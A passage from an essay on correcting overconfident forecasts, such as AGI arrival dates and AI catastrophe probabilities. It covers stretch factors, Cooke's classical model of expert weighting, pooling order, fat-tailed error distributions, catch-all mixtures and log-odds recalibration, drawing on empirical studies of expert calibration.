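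Stretching the forecasts throws away evidence if their original widths were right. But if both forecasters were overprecise by a factor of 1.9, odds of 7 to 1 were never justified, and the stretch removes only false confidence. Publishing either the unstretched ranges or k, which lets readers reverse the calculation, keeps the original forecasts available.

### Do people need the same correction?

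*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that the degree of overprecision varies a lot between people and between questions. Stretching every forecast by a single factor would do little harm if everyone were overprecise to the same degree.

Later studies found large differences between groups and between topics. Park and Budescu reanalysed the answers of 95 bank traders and finance students, whose ranges did worse on economics and finance than on general knowledge. They also found that business students forecasting share prices were only slightly overprecise. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices and cited an older study of auditors trained in detail to give probabilities. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed errors and ranges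 centred in the right place.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Stretch factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders and finance students, on economics and finance | 90% | 22% | 5.9 |
| The same people, on general knowledge | 90% | 33% | 3.9 |
| Students and IT workers, outside their own field | 90% | 41% | 3.1 |
| The same people, in their own field | 90% | 44% | 2.8 |
| Business students, on share prices | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |
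| Trained auditors, on account balances | 98% | 93% | 1.3 |

The auditors' 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide, so a common stretch would have made those worse.

McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals to give ranges for the answers to the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. When the answer was a percentage, the experts gave narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. These differences almost cancelled out, and the experts' ranges contained the correct answer 44% of the time, compared with 41% for novices. When the answer was a quantity, the experts' midpoints were again closer but their ranges were no narrower, and they contained the correct answer 43%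 of the time, compared with 36% for novices.

These results are fairly good support for a common factor. Experts and novices needed similar corrections on average, and stretching both would have kept the experts' ranges better centred than the novices' and, on the percentage questions, narrower. The results also count against leaving experts' ranges alone. When the researchers described the percentage questions to another 136 students, these students expected experts to have a hit rate of about 75%.

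But similar averages for two groups can conceal large differences within each group. The best evidence on individuals comes from professional studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 such studies with 530 experts. About a quarter of the experts passed a test of calibration. The others did so badly that a calibrated person would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as badly by luck.

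To test whether these differences were luck, the researchers shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a study 1,000 times. If the experts were interchangeable, their average accuracy score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers still estimated that experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

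Variation between questions matters too. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the truth fell within each expert's distribution in a study of ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On two of the 16 questions, nearly all the experts guessed too low. Experts often make the same mistake on the same question, which no personal stretch factor can correct. They may still differ in how overprecise they are, because someone who misses equally often on both sides looks average on this measure however narrow their ranges are.

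### What happens to a calibrated forecaster

Suppose one forecaster is perfectly calibrated and another gives ranges a third as wide as they should be. Their 80% intervals contain the truth 80% and 33% of the time, respectively. If we stretch both forecasters' intervals by a factor of 1.9, the hit rates become 98.5% and 58%. The average is 78%, close to the 80% target, but the first forecaster's ranges are now too wide and the second's are still too narrow.

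The effect is more striking on the log score, where the overprecise forecaster loses 2.90 nats more per question than the calibrated one before the stretch. Afterwards, the calibrated forecaster's ranges are 1.9 times too wide and the overprecise forecaster's are still about a third too narrow. These errors happen to lower the log score by almost the same amount, so the calibrated forecaster's lead falls to 0.01 nats. Using the same stretch for both therefore hides a difference in skill, at least from anyone who looks only at the log score.

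Stretching both forecasts still helps on average. It worsens the calibrated forecaster's score by 0.28 nats per question and improves the overprecise one's by 2.61. Someone who has to use both forecasts and can't tell which is which should probably stretch both. Knowing which is which would let them do better by stretching only the overprecise forecast, or by giving the calibrated forecaster more weight.

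### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of weighting experts, now known as the classical model. It leaves each expert's ranges as they are and changes how much weight each expert gets. The analyst first asks the experts calibration questions, usually about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The analyst then gives each expert two scores.

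The statistical accuracy score measures calibration. Over many questions, a calibrated expert should find the truth below their 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would depart from these proportions at least as far by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the truth falls below the 5th percentile once, above the 95th once, and four times on each side of the median within that range. The expert scores about 0.83. With three misses on one side of the range and two on the other, the score is about 0.014, roughly a sixtieth as much.

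The information score measures how sharp an expert's distribution is by comparing it with a very spread-out one that covers all the experts' answers. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a threshold, and weights the others by the product of their accuracy and information scores. The final forecast is the weighted average of their distributions. Accuracy dominates the weights because it can differ by several orders of magnitude between experts, while information varies much less. An expert therefore can't make up for frequent misses by giving very narrow ranges.

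Cooke and colleagues tested the method by calculating weights from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and applying them to the remaining 20%. The weighted mixture had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. Its accuracy was somewhat lower (0.43 on average, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster), but its higher information score more than made up for this. In an earlier test on 33 studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that weighting roughly doubled the information score, which is about equivalent to halving the width of a 90% range.

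These tests favour the method because they use the same kind of score it is designed to improve. A different measure also gives it some support. Colson and Cooke cite a large analysis of older studies in which the weighted mixture's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted mixture's in 74% of comparisons.

Other tests have been less favourable. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two other researchers did the same with 40 studies and found no significant advantage. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts predicted the tosses equally well, so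 they get equal weight and the mixture gives tails a 50% chance. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the mixture gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. The bias is real, but it doesn't prove that weighting would have won a fairer test in those studies.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts unequally was worthwhile. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that their evaluation had not used the public data on experts' performance.

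In practice, the weights can be very unstable. In the ice sheet study, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight it ranged from zero to 100%. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that ten questions are enough to detect only large differences between experts. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, tested the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that it can help but comes with "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

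### Which AI questions could serve as tests?

Hemming and colleagues say a good calibration question should draw on the same knowledge as the main question and have the same format. It should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert couldn't form a reasonable view. Ideally it should be about the future, and at least two people who know the field should review it.

Questions about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete, and data centre construction could meet these conditions over a year or two. Asking for dates rather than scores would better match the format of an AGI forecast. For example, forecasters could give percentiles for when an AI system will first reach a certain score. To avoid counting only the milestones that arrive early, the analyst could check the probabilities forecasters gave for arrival by a fixed date.

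The questions also need to depend on different things, since one improvement in language models can raise many benchmark scores at once. A mix of questions about technical progress, spending, physical construction and business use would be a better test. Even then, the classical model would give more weight to forecasters who do well on short-term questions that analysts can check, and that skill may not carry over to predicting AGI dates.

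Without test questions, weights have to come from judgement. In a review of forecasts from around 2022, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each forecast and averaged their answers. The forecasting group Samotsvety got a weight of 0.40, Metaculus 0.23 and a large survey of AI researchers 0.08. Epoch AI noted that Metaculus had a strong general record but unclear accuracy on long-term AI questions. It also warned that the combined date for the explicit models depended on these weights, and even more on the method of combining the forecasts.

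### Should pooling come before stretching?

Combining forecasts that disagree already widens the result if we average the probabilities. TU Delft's *3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles* gives an example where one expert's 90% range is 2 to 10 and another's is 75 to 90. Mixing the two forecasts equally gives a range of 2 to 90. Even if the first expert gets 90% of the weight, the range is 2 to 86.

Averaging the ends of the ranges instead doesn't have this effect. Cooke and colleagues point out that ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 would average to 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts thought very unlikely to contain the truth. Colson and Cooke report that forecasts made this way failed a test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

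For the early and late forecasters, with medians of 4 and 16 years, the combined median is 8 years whichever method we use, but the 80% interval varies enormously:

| Method | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Average the ends on the logarithmic scale | 3.3 to 20 years |
| Mix the two forecasts equally | 2.2 to 29 years |
| Stretch each by 1.9, then mix | 1.2 to 55 years |
| Mix, then stretch the result by 1.9 | 0.7 to 92 years |

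Stretching by 1.9, whether before or after mixing, can be too much even if both forecasters are overprecise by that factor. Part of each forecaster's error is their disagreement with the other, and mixing already adds width to account for that. For any two forecasts, the squared error of the midpoint equals their average squared error minus the square of half the gap between them. If the forecasters' typical error on the logarithmic scale is 1.9 × 0.7, or 1.33, and half the gap is 0.69, the midpoint's typical error is about 1.13. The mixture already has a standard deviation of 0.98, so it needs to be stretched by only about 1.15, which gives a range of 1.8 to 35 years. This assumes forecasters usually disagree by about this much. If they agreed closely because they shared a mistake, mixing would add almost no width and most of the 1.9 stretch would still be needed.

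Park and Budescu found the same pattern in real forecasts. They combined the business students' ranges by taking the lower quartile of the low ends and the upper quartile of the high ends. Individually, the students' 90% ranges contained the truth 82% of the time, but the combined ranges from groups of four or more contained it more than 90% of the time. Stretching each student's range first would have pushed that rate even further above 90%. The traders and finance students were so overprecise that averaging the ends of their ranges produced ranges that contained the truth far less than 90% of the time, even in groups of 64.

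The safest order is therefore to pool the forecasts, measure the hit rate of similarly pooled forecasts, and stretch only by what is still missing. This matters for Ord's proposed mixture of three forecasters, which already gets some of its width from their disagreement. (Averaging single probabilities raises a different problem, since the average can be too moderate and may need to move away from 50%.)

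### The case for a common factor

The best argument for applying the same stretch factor to everyone is that most people's records on AI are too short to support a personal one. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had given 80% ranges for all seven questions in Epoch AI's survey for 2025, and the questions were independent, there would be a 15% chance that four or fewer ranges contained the truth. That result would suggest a stretch factor of at least 1.6, even though the forecaster needs none. A forecaster whose ranges contain the truth only half the time would have a 23% chance of getting at least five right, and might not be corrected at all. Since AI outcomes tend to move together, the real uncertainty about a forecaster's calibration is larger.

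A common factor can also work well when someone has checked it against many results. One of Gelman's readers described how Ratings Central, a rating system for players, asks tournament directors to imagine the best and worst new player they expect. Dividing that range by six to get a standard deviation didn't work, so the system switched to dividing by four, which did. The change stretched every director's distribution by a factor of 1.5. The system didn't need a separate factor for each director, although its staff often had to help directors with their estimates.

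A widening factor can combine what is known about forecasters in general with each forecaster's own record. Clemen and Lichtendahl's pooled method starts a new expert with a correction learned from other experts, and can then give more weight to the expert's own results as they accumulate. For AI, the starting factor should come from AI forecasts where possible. Epoch AI's survey suggests a factor of about 1.07 for forecasts a year ahead, which would remove about 13% of the evidence separating two forecasters, compared with 72% for a factor of 1.9.

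## What can be done instead of stretching the whole range?

Stretching widens a forecast by the same proportion everywhere, but a forecaster's doubts may be more specific. Someone whose 80% interval for AGI is 2 to 12.5 years may think the interval is about right but suspect that when such intervals miss, they sometimes miss by decades. Fatter tails correct for this. If the forecaster instead suspects that the reasoning behind the whole interval is mistaken, mixing in a second, much broader forecast makes more sense.

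### When the spread is itself uncertain

Using the normal curve in the running example means treating its standard deviation, 0.715 on the logarithmic scale, as exactly right. Suppose the forecaster instead thinks the right value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and averages the two curves. The 80% interval is then 1.9 to 12.9 years, almost the same as before. But the chance of a wait of more than 31 years (2.5 times the late end of the original interval) rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. Nearly all of that 1.7% comes from the wide curve, since the chance is 3.3% under the wide curve and about 0.01% under the narrow one. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely because a wider spread adds far more probability to the tails than a narrower one removes.

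For any range of possible spreads, the averaged curve is

p(x) = ∫ f(t) · [1/(t√(2π))] · exp(−x²/(2t²)) dt

where x is the distance from the median on the logarithmic scale, t is a possible spread, and f(t) is the probability density the forecaster gives to that spread. If f(t) is concentrated on one value, the result is a normal curve. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, sets out the standard case in which it isn't. Someone who has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations should predict the next one with a Student-t curve, whose density is proportional to

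[1 + x²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

Here s sets the width, and ν, the degrees of freedom, sets the thickness of the tails. In the simplest version, ν is the number of past observations, so fewer observations give fatter tails. As ν grows, the curve approaches a normal distribution.

A Student-t curve with 3 degrees of freedom therefore suits a forecaster who has learned the spread from only three past errors. If we scale it to match the running example's 80% interval, the chance of a wait of more than 31 years rises from 0.5% under the normal curve to 2.3%. The chance of waiting more than a century rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 0.6%. The 50% range narrows slightly, from 3.1 to 8.1 years under the normal curve to 3.3 to 7.7 years.

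If the normal curve was right all along, switching to the Student-t curve worsens the average log score by only 0.04, while stretching the range by a factor of 1.9 worsens it by 0.28. But fattening the tails this way can't fix an interval that is too narrow, so 80% intervals that contain the truth only half the time will still contain it only half the time afterwards. Stretching is the right correction when too many outcomes fall just outside the interval, and a fatter tail is right when the number of misses is normal but a few are enormous.

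### Do experts' errors have fat tails?

In science, large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, by the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), compared old measurements of particles and atomic nuclei with new ones at least four times as precise. Shlyakhter divided each gap between old and new by the error stated for the old measurement. The 1961 value for the electron's mass, for instance, was 3.3 stated errors away from the 1990 value. On a normal curve, 5% of gaps should exceed two stated errors, but 15% to 30% did. About 5% exceeded four, roughly 700 times as many as a normal curve predicts.

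Stretching can't reproduce this pattern. Widening a normal curve by a factor of 1.56 would put 20% of the gaps beyond two stated errors, but only 1% beyond four. Shlyakhter found that a widened normal curve fitted the combined data badly enough to rule it out. Adding a small constant background to the widened curve gave a good fit, and this is much like stretching a forecast and then mixing in a very broad one.

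His preferred model averages over possible spreads at least as large as the stated one, since experts are mostly overconfident. A single parameter, u, controls how much larger the true spread may be. A u of about 1 fitted physical measurements. At that value, a 95% interval has to extend 3.8 stated errors on each side instead of 1.96, and a stated 80% interval would contain the truth only about 56% of the time, so the model widens the centre of the distribution as well as the tails.

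In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), Shlyakhter also studied forecasts, which are closer to the problem of dating AGI than measurements are. One set was United Nations projections from the early 1970s of countries' populations in 1985. Another was American projections of energy production and use in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Both fitted a u of about 3, far worse than the measurements. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat closer to the truth than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the stated range were about as common.

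I would not use a u of 3 for AI forecasts, because the projections behind it came with low and high scenarios rather than stated probabilities. Shlyakhter assumed each pair of scenarios was a 68% range. He also left out 31 of the 164 countries because of extreme errors, and about a quarter of the energy projections because they missed by more than 100 times the assumed standard error. Misses that large suggest many of the scenarios were never meant to cover the full uncertainty. The result is better evidence of what happens when readers treat scenarios as probability ranges than of how overconfident the forecasters were.

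The largest study is *Not Normal* (2016) by David Bailey, another physicist. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and divided the gap between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined stated error. Student-t curves fitted these ratios far better than anything else he tried, with 3.3 degrees of freedom for medical research, 2.8 for particle physics, 2.0 for nuclear physics and 1.6 for the comparisons between laboratories. Gaps of more than five combined stated errors made up 2% of the medical pairs and 12% of the pairs from different laboratories. A normal curve would produce such gaps less than once in a million pairs.

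Bailey also found that researchers judged the typical size of their errors fairly well. Understating every error by the same factor would only have produced a wider normal curve, so he looked for another cause of the fat tails. In his explanation, scientists look for hidden mistakes by repeating a measurement under different conditions and seeing whether the answer changes, and they are more likely to catch larger mistakes. But the checks usually share people, equipment and theory, so few are truly independent, and a large mistake occasionally survives. In 1996, for example, Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for the gravitational constant 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the faulty assumption.

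AI forecasters have fewer independent checks than physicists, so their errors could plausibly have tails at least as fat. This is only an analogy, because measuring a fixed quantity repeatedly is different from forecasting a single event. Bailey's method also can't detect a mistake that every laboratory shares, so the true tails may be fatter than the ones he measured.

The two studies differ on the far tail. It shrinks exponentially in Shlyakhter's model but more slowly, as a power of the distance, in Bailey's. Bailey points out that the earlier studies with exponential tails had all excluded some measurements. Shlyakhter, for example, had dropped every gap larger than ten times the stated error to keep out blunders. That is reasonable for studying ordinary errors, but a forecaster who wants to allow for blunders needs to include those gaps.

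### A catch-all for faulty reasoning

A Student-t version of the running example still has its median at five years. If the reasoning behind the forecast is wrong, for example because AGI requires something today's methods can't provide, the right median could be much later. A catch-all mixture allows for this by reserving some probability for a broad distribution that doesn't depend on the forecaster's main argument.

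Suppose the running example gets 80% of the weight. The other 20% goes to a distribution with a median of 25 years and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, which has an 80% interval of about 5 to 116 years. The median of the mixture is about 6 years, and the chance of a wait of more than 31 years is about 9%. Stretching the running example by 1.9 gives the same 9%, but the two forecasts differ greatly about the next few years:

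| Forecast | 80% interval | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | After 31 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 to 12.5 years | 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2 to 12.5 years | 3% | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Catch-all mixture | 2.2 to 28 years | 1% | 8% | 9% | 2.5% |
| Stretched by 1.9 | 0.9 to 28.5 years | 12% | 25% | 9% | 1.4% |

The mixture lowers the chance of AGI within two years because the catch-all puts that chance at only 2%. Stretching the whole range raises the chance to 25%, which makes little sense if the forecaster's worry is that an unknown obstacle will cause a long delay.

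A mixture also determines how the forecast should change if AGI doesn't arrive. Suppose 12.5 years pass without it. The running example gave this a 10% chance and the catch-all 72%, so the weight on the catch-all rises from 20% to 64%. The forecaster should then expect to wait about another 12 years. Without the catch-all, the forecaster would expect AGI within about four more years, even though the outcome had counted against the original argument.

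The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the 20% weight. A weight of 5% gives a 2.6% chance that AGI takes more than 31 years, while a weight of 40% gives a 17% chance. The catch-all's median also matters. If it were 5 years instead of 25, the chance of AGI within two years would rise to 12% rather than fall to 8%. Leaving out the catch-all doesn't avoid these judgements, because it amounts to choosing a weight of zero. The best evidence for the weight would be how often the main argument behind similar forecasts turned out to be wrong, but AI forecasting has too short a record to give a reliable figure.

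Forecasters can at least make the choice easy to undo, as Shlyakhter recommends for safety factors, by publishing the main forecast, the catch-all and the weight separately. A wrong weight also does little harm if the main forecast is good. In the running example, the mixture's density is always at least 80% of the main forecast's, so mixing can worsen the log score by at most 0.22.

### One-sided tails and the chance of "never"

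The Student-t curve puts more probability in both tails, which raises the chance of AGI within a year from about 1% to 3%. A forecaster who knows enough about the coming year to reject that increase can keep the normal curve below the median and use the Student-t curve above it. Each half still holds 50% of the probability, so the median and the 80% interval stay the same. The combined forecast keeps the normal curve's chance of about 1% for arrival within a year and the Student-t curve's 2.3% chance of a wait longer than 31 years.

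Treating the two sides separately has some precedent. Shlyakhter's fit to the physical measurements improved when he used different curves for positive and negative errors. AI passed several benchmarks much sooner than forecasters expected, so a forecaster who worries about missing a sudden advance should fatten the early tail rather than the late one. A forecaster who also worries about missing a long delay should fatten both tails.

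Neither a fat tail nor an ordinary catch-all covers the possibility that AGI never arrives. Every curve used so far implies that it eventually will, and the Student-t version of the running example gives only a 0.1% chance of a wait of more than 1,000 years. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a permanent ban, the collapse of civilisation or some basic impossibility will prevent AGI should state that 5% separately and spread the other 95% over dates.

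In the running example, this moves the median from 5 to 5.2 years and the late end of the 80% interval from 12.5 to about 16 years. With a 10% chance of "never", the 90th percentile has no date, because the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date approaches 90% but never reaches it. The 80% interval then runs from about two years to "never", which describes the forecast correctly and is more informative than using a distant date to stand for "never". Forecasters who leave out this possibility can say that their dates assume AGI will arrive.

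### How thick should the tail be?

A record of past forecasts usually contains too few extreme outcomes to show which curve is right. Suppose a forecaster has 20 resolved forecasts like the running example, and call an outcome extreme if it is at least twice as far from the median as the end of the 80% interval, measured on the logarithmic scale. There is a 39% chance of seeing no extreme outcomes if the Student-t curve with 3 degrees of freedom is right, and a 19% chance of seeing at least one if the normal curve is right.

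The choice of curve matters more the further into the future we look. For Bailey's best group of national laboratories, measurements of physical standards fit a curve with about 10 degrees of freedom, while his nuclear data fit one with about 2. If we fit both curves to the running example's 80% interval, the chance of waiting more than 31 years is 1% with 10 degrees of freedom and 3.2% with 2. The chance of waiting more than a century rises from 0.06% with 10 degrees of freedom to 1.3% with 2, which is about twenty times as high.

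Conte and Kelly (2021) write in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, that even a very late 95th percentile doesn't prove that a tail is fat. A thin-tailed curve with a large spread can have the same percentile.

Simulating more outcomes doesn't necessarily help. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) ran three models of the climate and the economy 100,000 times each to estimate the harm done by emitting more carbon dioxide. Two of the models had thin tails. In the third, FUND, the tail was so fat at low discount rates (which give more weight to harm in the distant future) that the average harm might not be finite. But in one central set of runs, the results suggested an infinite average when the tail included only the most extreme half a per cent of runs, and a finite one when it included more. The tails also partly reflected the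 modellers' assumptions. PAGE, one of the thin-tailed models, draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, which rule out the most extreme results.

Often the only option is to borrow the tail of the error distribution from another field, but the result can then depend almost entirely on the borrowed tail. Shlyakhter estimated the chance that sea level would rise by more than 1.5 metres by 2050. The normal curve gave about 5 in a million. He had no record of errors in sea-level forecasts, so he used a u of 1 from physical measurements and got 1.8%, about 3,400 times as much. The normal curve's figure was probably far too low, but 1.8% isn't a measured risk, because it relies on errors from another field.

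### When the tail takes over

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that a fat tail can dominate a calculation, however small its probability. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change might make much poorer. The less people have, the more an extra unit is worth to them, and in the usual economic model this value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal curve with a known spread, extreme poverty is so improbable that the average value stays finite. But if the spread has to be estimated, the normal curve becomes a Student-t curve, and the average is infinite because the probability of disaster shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows.

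Assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum easily removes the infinity. But the answer then depends on the minimum, and Weitzman saw no good way to choose between, say, 1% and 0.1% of today's consumption. More data would help with any fixed minimum, but with any finite amount of data, a low enough minimum would still change the answer.

The running example has the same problem if we ask for the average wait. The average is 6.5 years with the normal curve but infinite with any Student-t curve on the logarithmic scale, because converting logarithms back into years makes the distant dates grow faster than their probabilities shrink. With 3 degrees of freedom, the average is about 9 years if we count every arrival after 1,000 years as if it came at 1,000. Raising that limit to a million years raises the average to about 150 years, even though the forecast for the next century is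 the same.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail produces Weitzman's result only if the loss also grows without limit, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probability. He thought this assumption unrealistic. Taken literally, it would require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. If the loss from the worst disaster is enormous but finite, disasters stop mattering once they are improbable enough. Nordhaus also noted that the worst outcomes may not affect which policy is best if no policy can prevent them.

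His reply works well for dates. Hardly anyone would plan differently for AGI in a million years than for AGI in a thousand, so a calculation that depends on the difference doesn't help with planning. Instead of the average wait, forecasters who use fat tails should report medians, other percentiles and the chance of arrival by particular dates, none of which depend on where a very distant tail is cut off.

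## Does the same correction work for the probability of an AI catastrophe?

We can widen the range of dates in a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is a single number. Correcting it for overconfidence means raising or lowering it, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it might be wrong.

Published estimates differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The estimates also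 describe different events, since some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

### Softening needs an anchor

Researchers usually recalibrate single probabilities on the log-odds scale. Han and Budescu describe the standard formula, the linear log-odds transformation, which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, p′:

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = γ ln[p/(1 − p)] + τ

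The slope γ spreads probabilities apart or draws them together, and the intercept τ shifts them all up or down. If τ is zero, a γ below 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. A γ of one half halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1 to 10, or 9%. A 90% probability has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%.

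To pull probabilities towards another anchor, a, we set τ to (1 − γ) ln[a/(1 − a)]. The table shows the effect of halving the distance to each of four anchors. The last two anchors are median estimates, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports both estimates.

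| Anchor | 1% becomes | 10% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 25% | 75% |
| 5%, an assumed base rate | 2.3% | 7% | 41% |
| 3%, the median AI expert | 1.7% | 5.5% | 35% |
| 0.38%, the median superforecaster | 0.6% | 2% | 16% |

Someone who starts at 10% can therefore end up anywhere from 2% to 25% after the same amount of softening. Hinton seems to have made this kind of adjustment. In 2024 he put the risk at over 50% based on his own impression, but at 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's views. Halving the distance in log odds from 50% to the experts' median of 3% gives 15%, though nothing suggests he used a formula.

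As with entropy over dates, the result of softening a forecast towards 50% depends on how we divide up the possibilities, so 50% is not a neutral anchor even though it seems to favour neither side. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a 1% chance. Softening the total of 10% towards 50% gives 25%, but softening each of the ten separately gives 9% each, or 91% in total. Han and Budescu's formula for C possible outcomes, whose fixed point is 1/C, has the same problem. With γ at one half, a 1% chance of extinction becomes 9% if the only alternative is "no extinction", 6.6% if the forecaster lists three outcomes and 3.2% if there are ten.

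A base rate is a better anchor when one exists. Insurers, for example, can start from the accident rate of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, list the comparisons people have tried for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 5% in the table is only an illustration, and a forecaster who adopted it would need to defend it like any other estimate.

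### What "10% to 90%" can mean

Some people give a range for the probability itself. Lists of public estimates attribute 10% to 90% to Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, dated July 2023. On its own, the range doesn't include a deadline or a definition of the catastrophe. It also can't have a hit rate, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show whether the right probability was between 10% and 90%.

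Such a range can still be informative as a description of which opinions the speaker thinks are reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, used the same two numbers this way in 2022. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where transformative AI came soon.

A range may also show how much the answer depends on something nobody knows yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. (A catastrophe here means AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.) Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would give 6%. Publishing the 2% and the 10% as well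 lets a reader who is 90% sure of rapid progress calculate 9.2% instead.

Or the range may be a forecast of how far the speaker's own estimate will move. Robins put the probability at 3.38% in one article and, about a year later, at 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a sixfold increase in the odds. The two decimal places in the first article gave readers no sign that the estimate would change so much, but a range could have given some warning.

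Whichever of these a forecaster means, someone who has to make a single choice may need only the average. If f(p) is the weight the forecaster gives to each possible probability p, the overall chance of the event is

P = ∫ p f(p) dp

A bet on an event whose probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90% has the same expected value as a bet on an event with a 50% chance. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If the reduction were equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 points, the expected number of lives saved would be the same.

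The spread matters again as soon as the forecaster can learn something. Suppose the annual chance of a disaster is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability. The chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster is then 42%, because the low rate might be the true one. Treating the 10% average as a known rate would give only 12%. After ten years without a disaster, the low rate is much more likely, and the chance for the following year falls to about 3%, while a forecaster who kept only the average would still say 10%.

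Defenders of imprecise probabilities object to averaging at all. They represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities, because averaging requires weights and the evidence may not support any particular ones. For a range of 0.1% to 10%, the average is about 5% if every percentage point gets equal weight, but 2.1% if every doubling does. A single figure also doesn't distinguish a coin we have tossed thousands of times from one we have never seen, since we might give heads 50% for both.

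A range of probabilities is hard to act on. Suppose one bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But someone whose range is 10% to 90%, and who judges each bet by the least favourable probability in that range, will refuse both. Judging the bets together avoids this, though real choices often come one at a time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, accepts that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but argues that we have to work with them anyway when doing nothing is one of the options. A forecaster can publish both the range and the weighted average, and explain how they chose the weights.

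### Why doubt raises a small estimate

When a forecaster does have a distribution over possible probabilities, we can stretch it, but the average doesn't stay put as the median does. Suppose the median is 1% and the logarithm of the probability follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of s. The average is then

1% × exp(s²/2)

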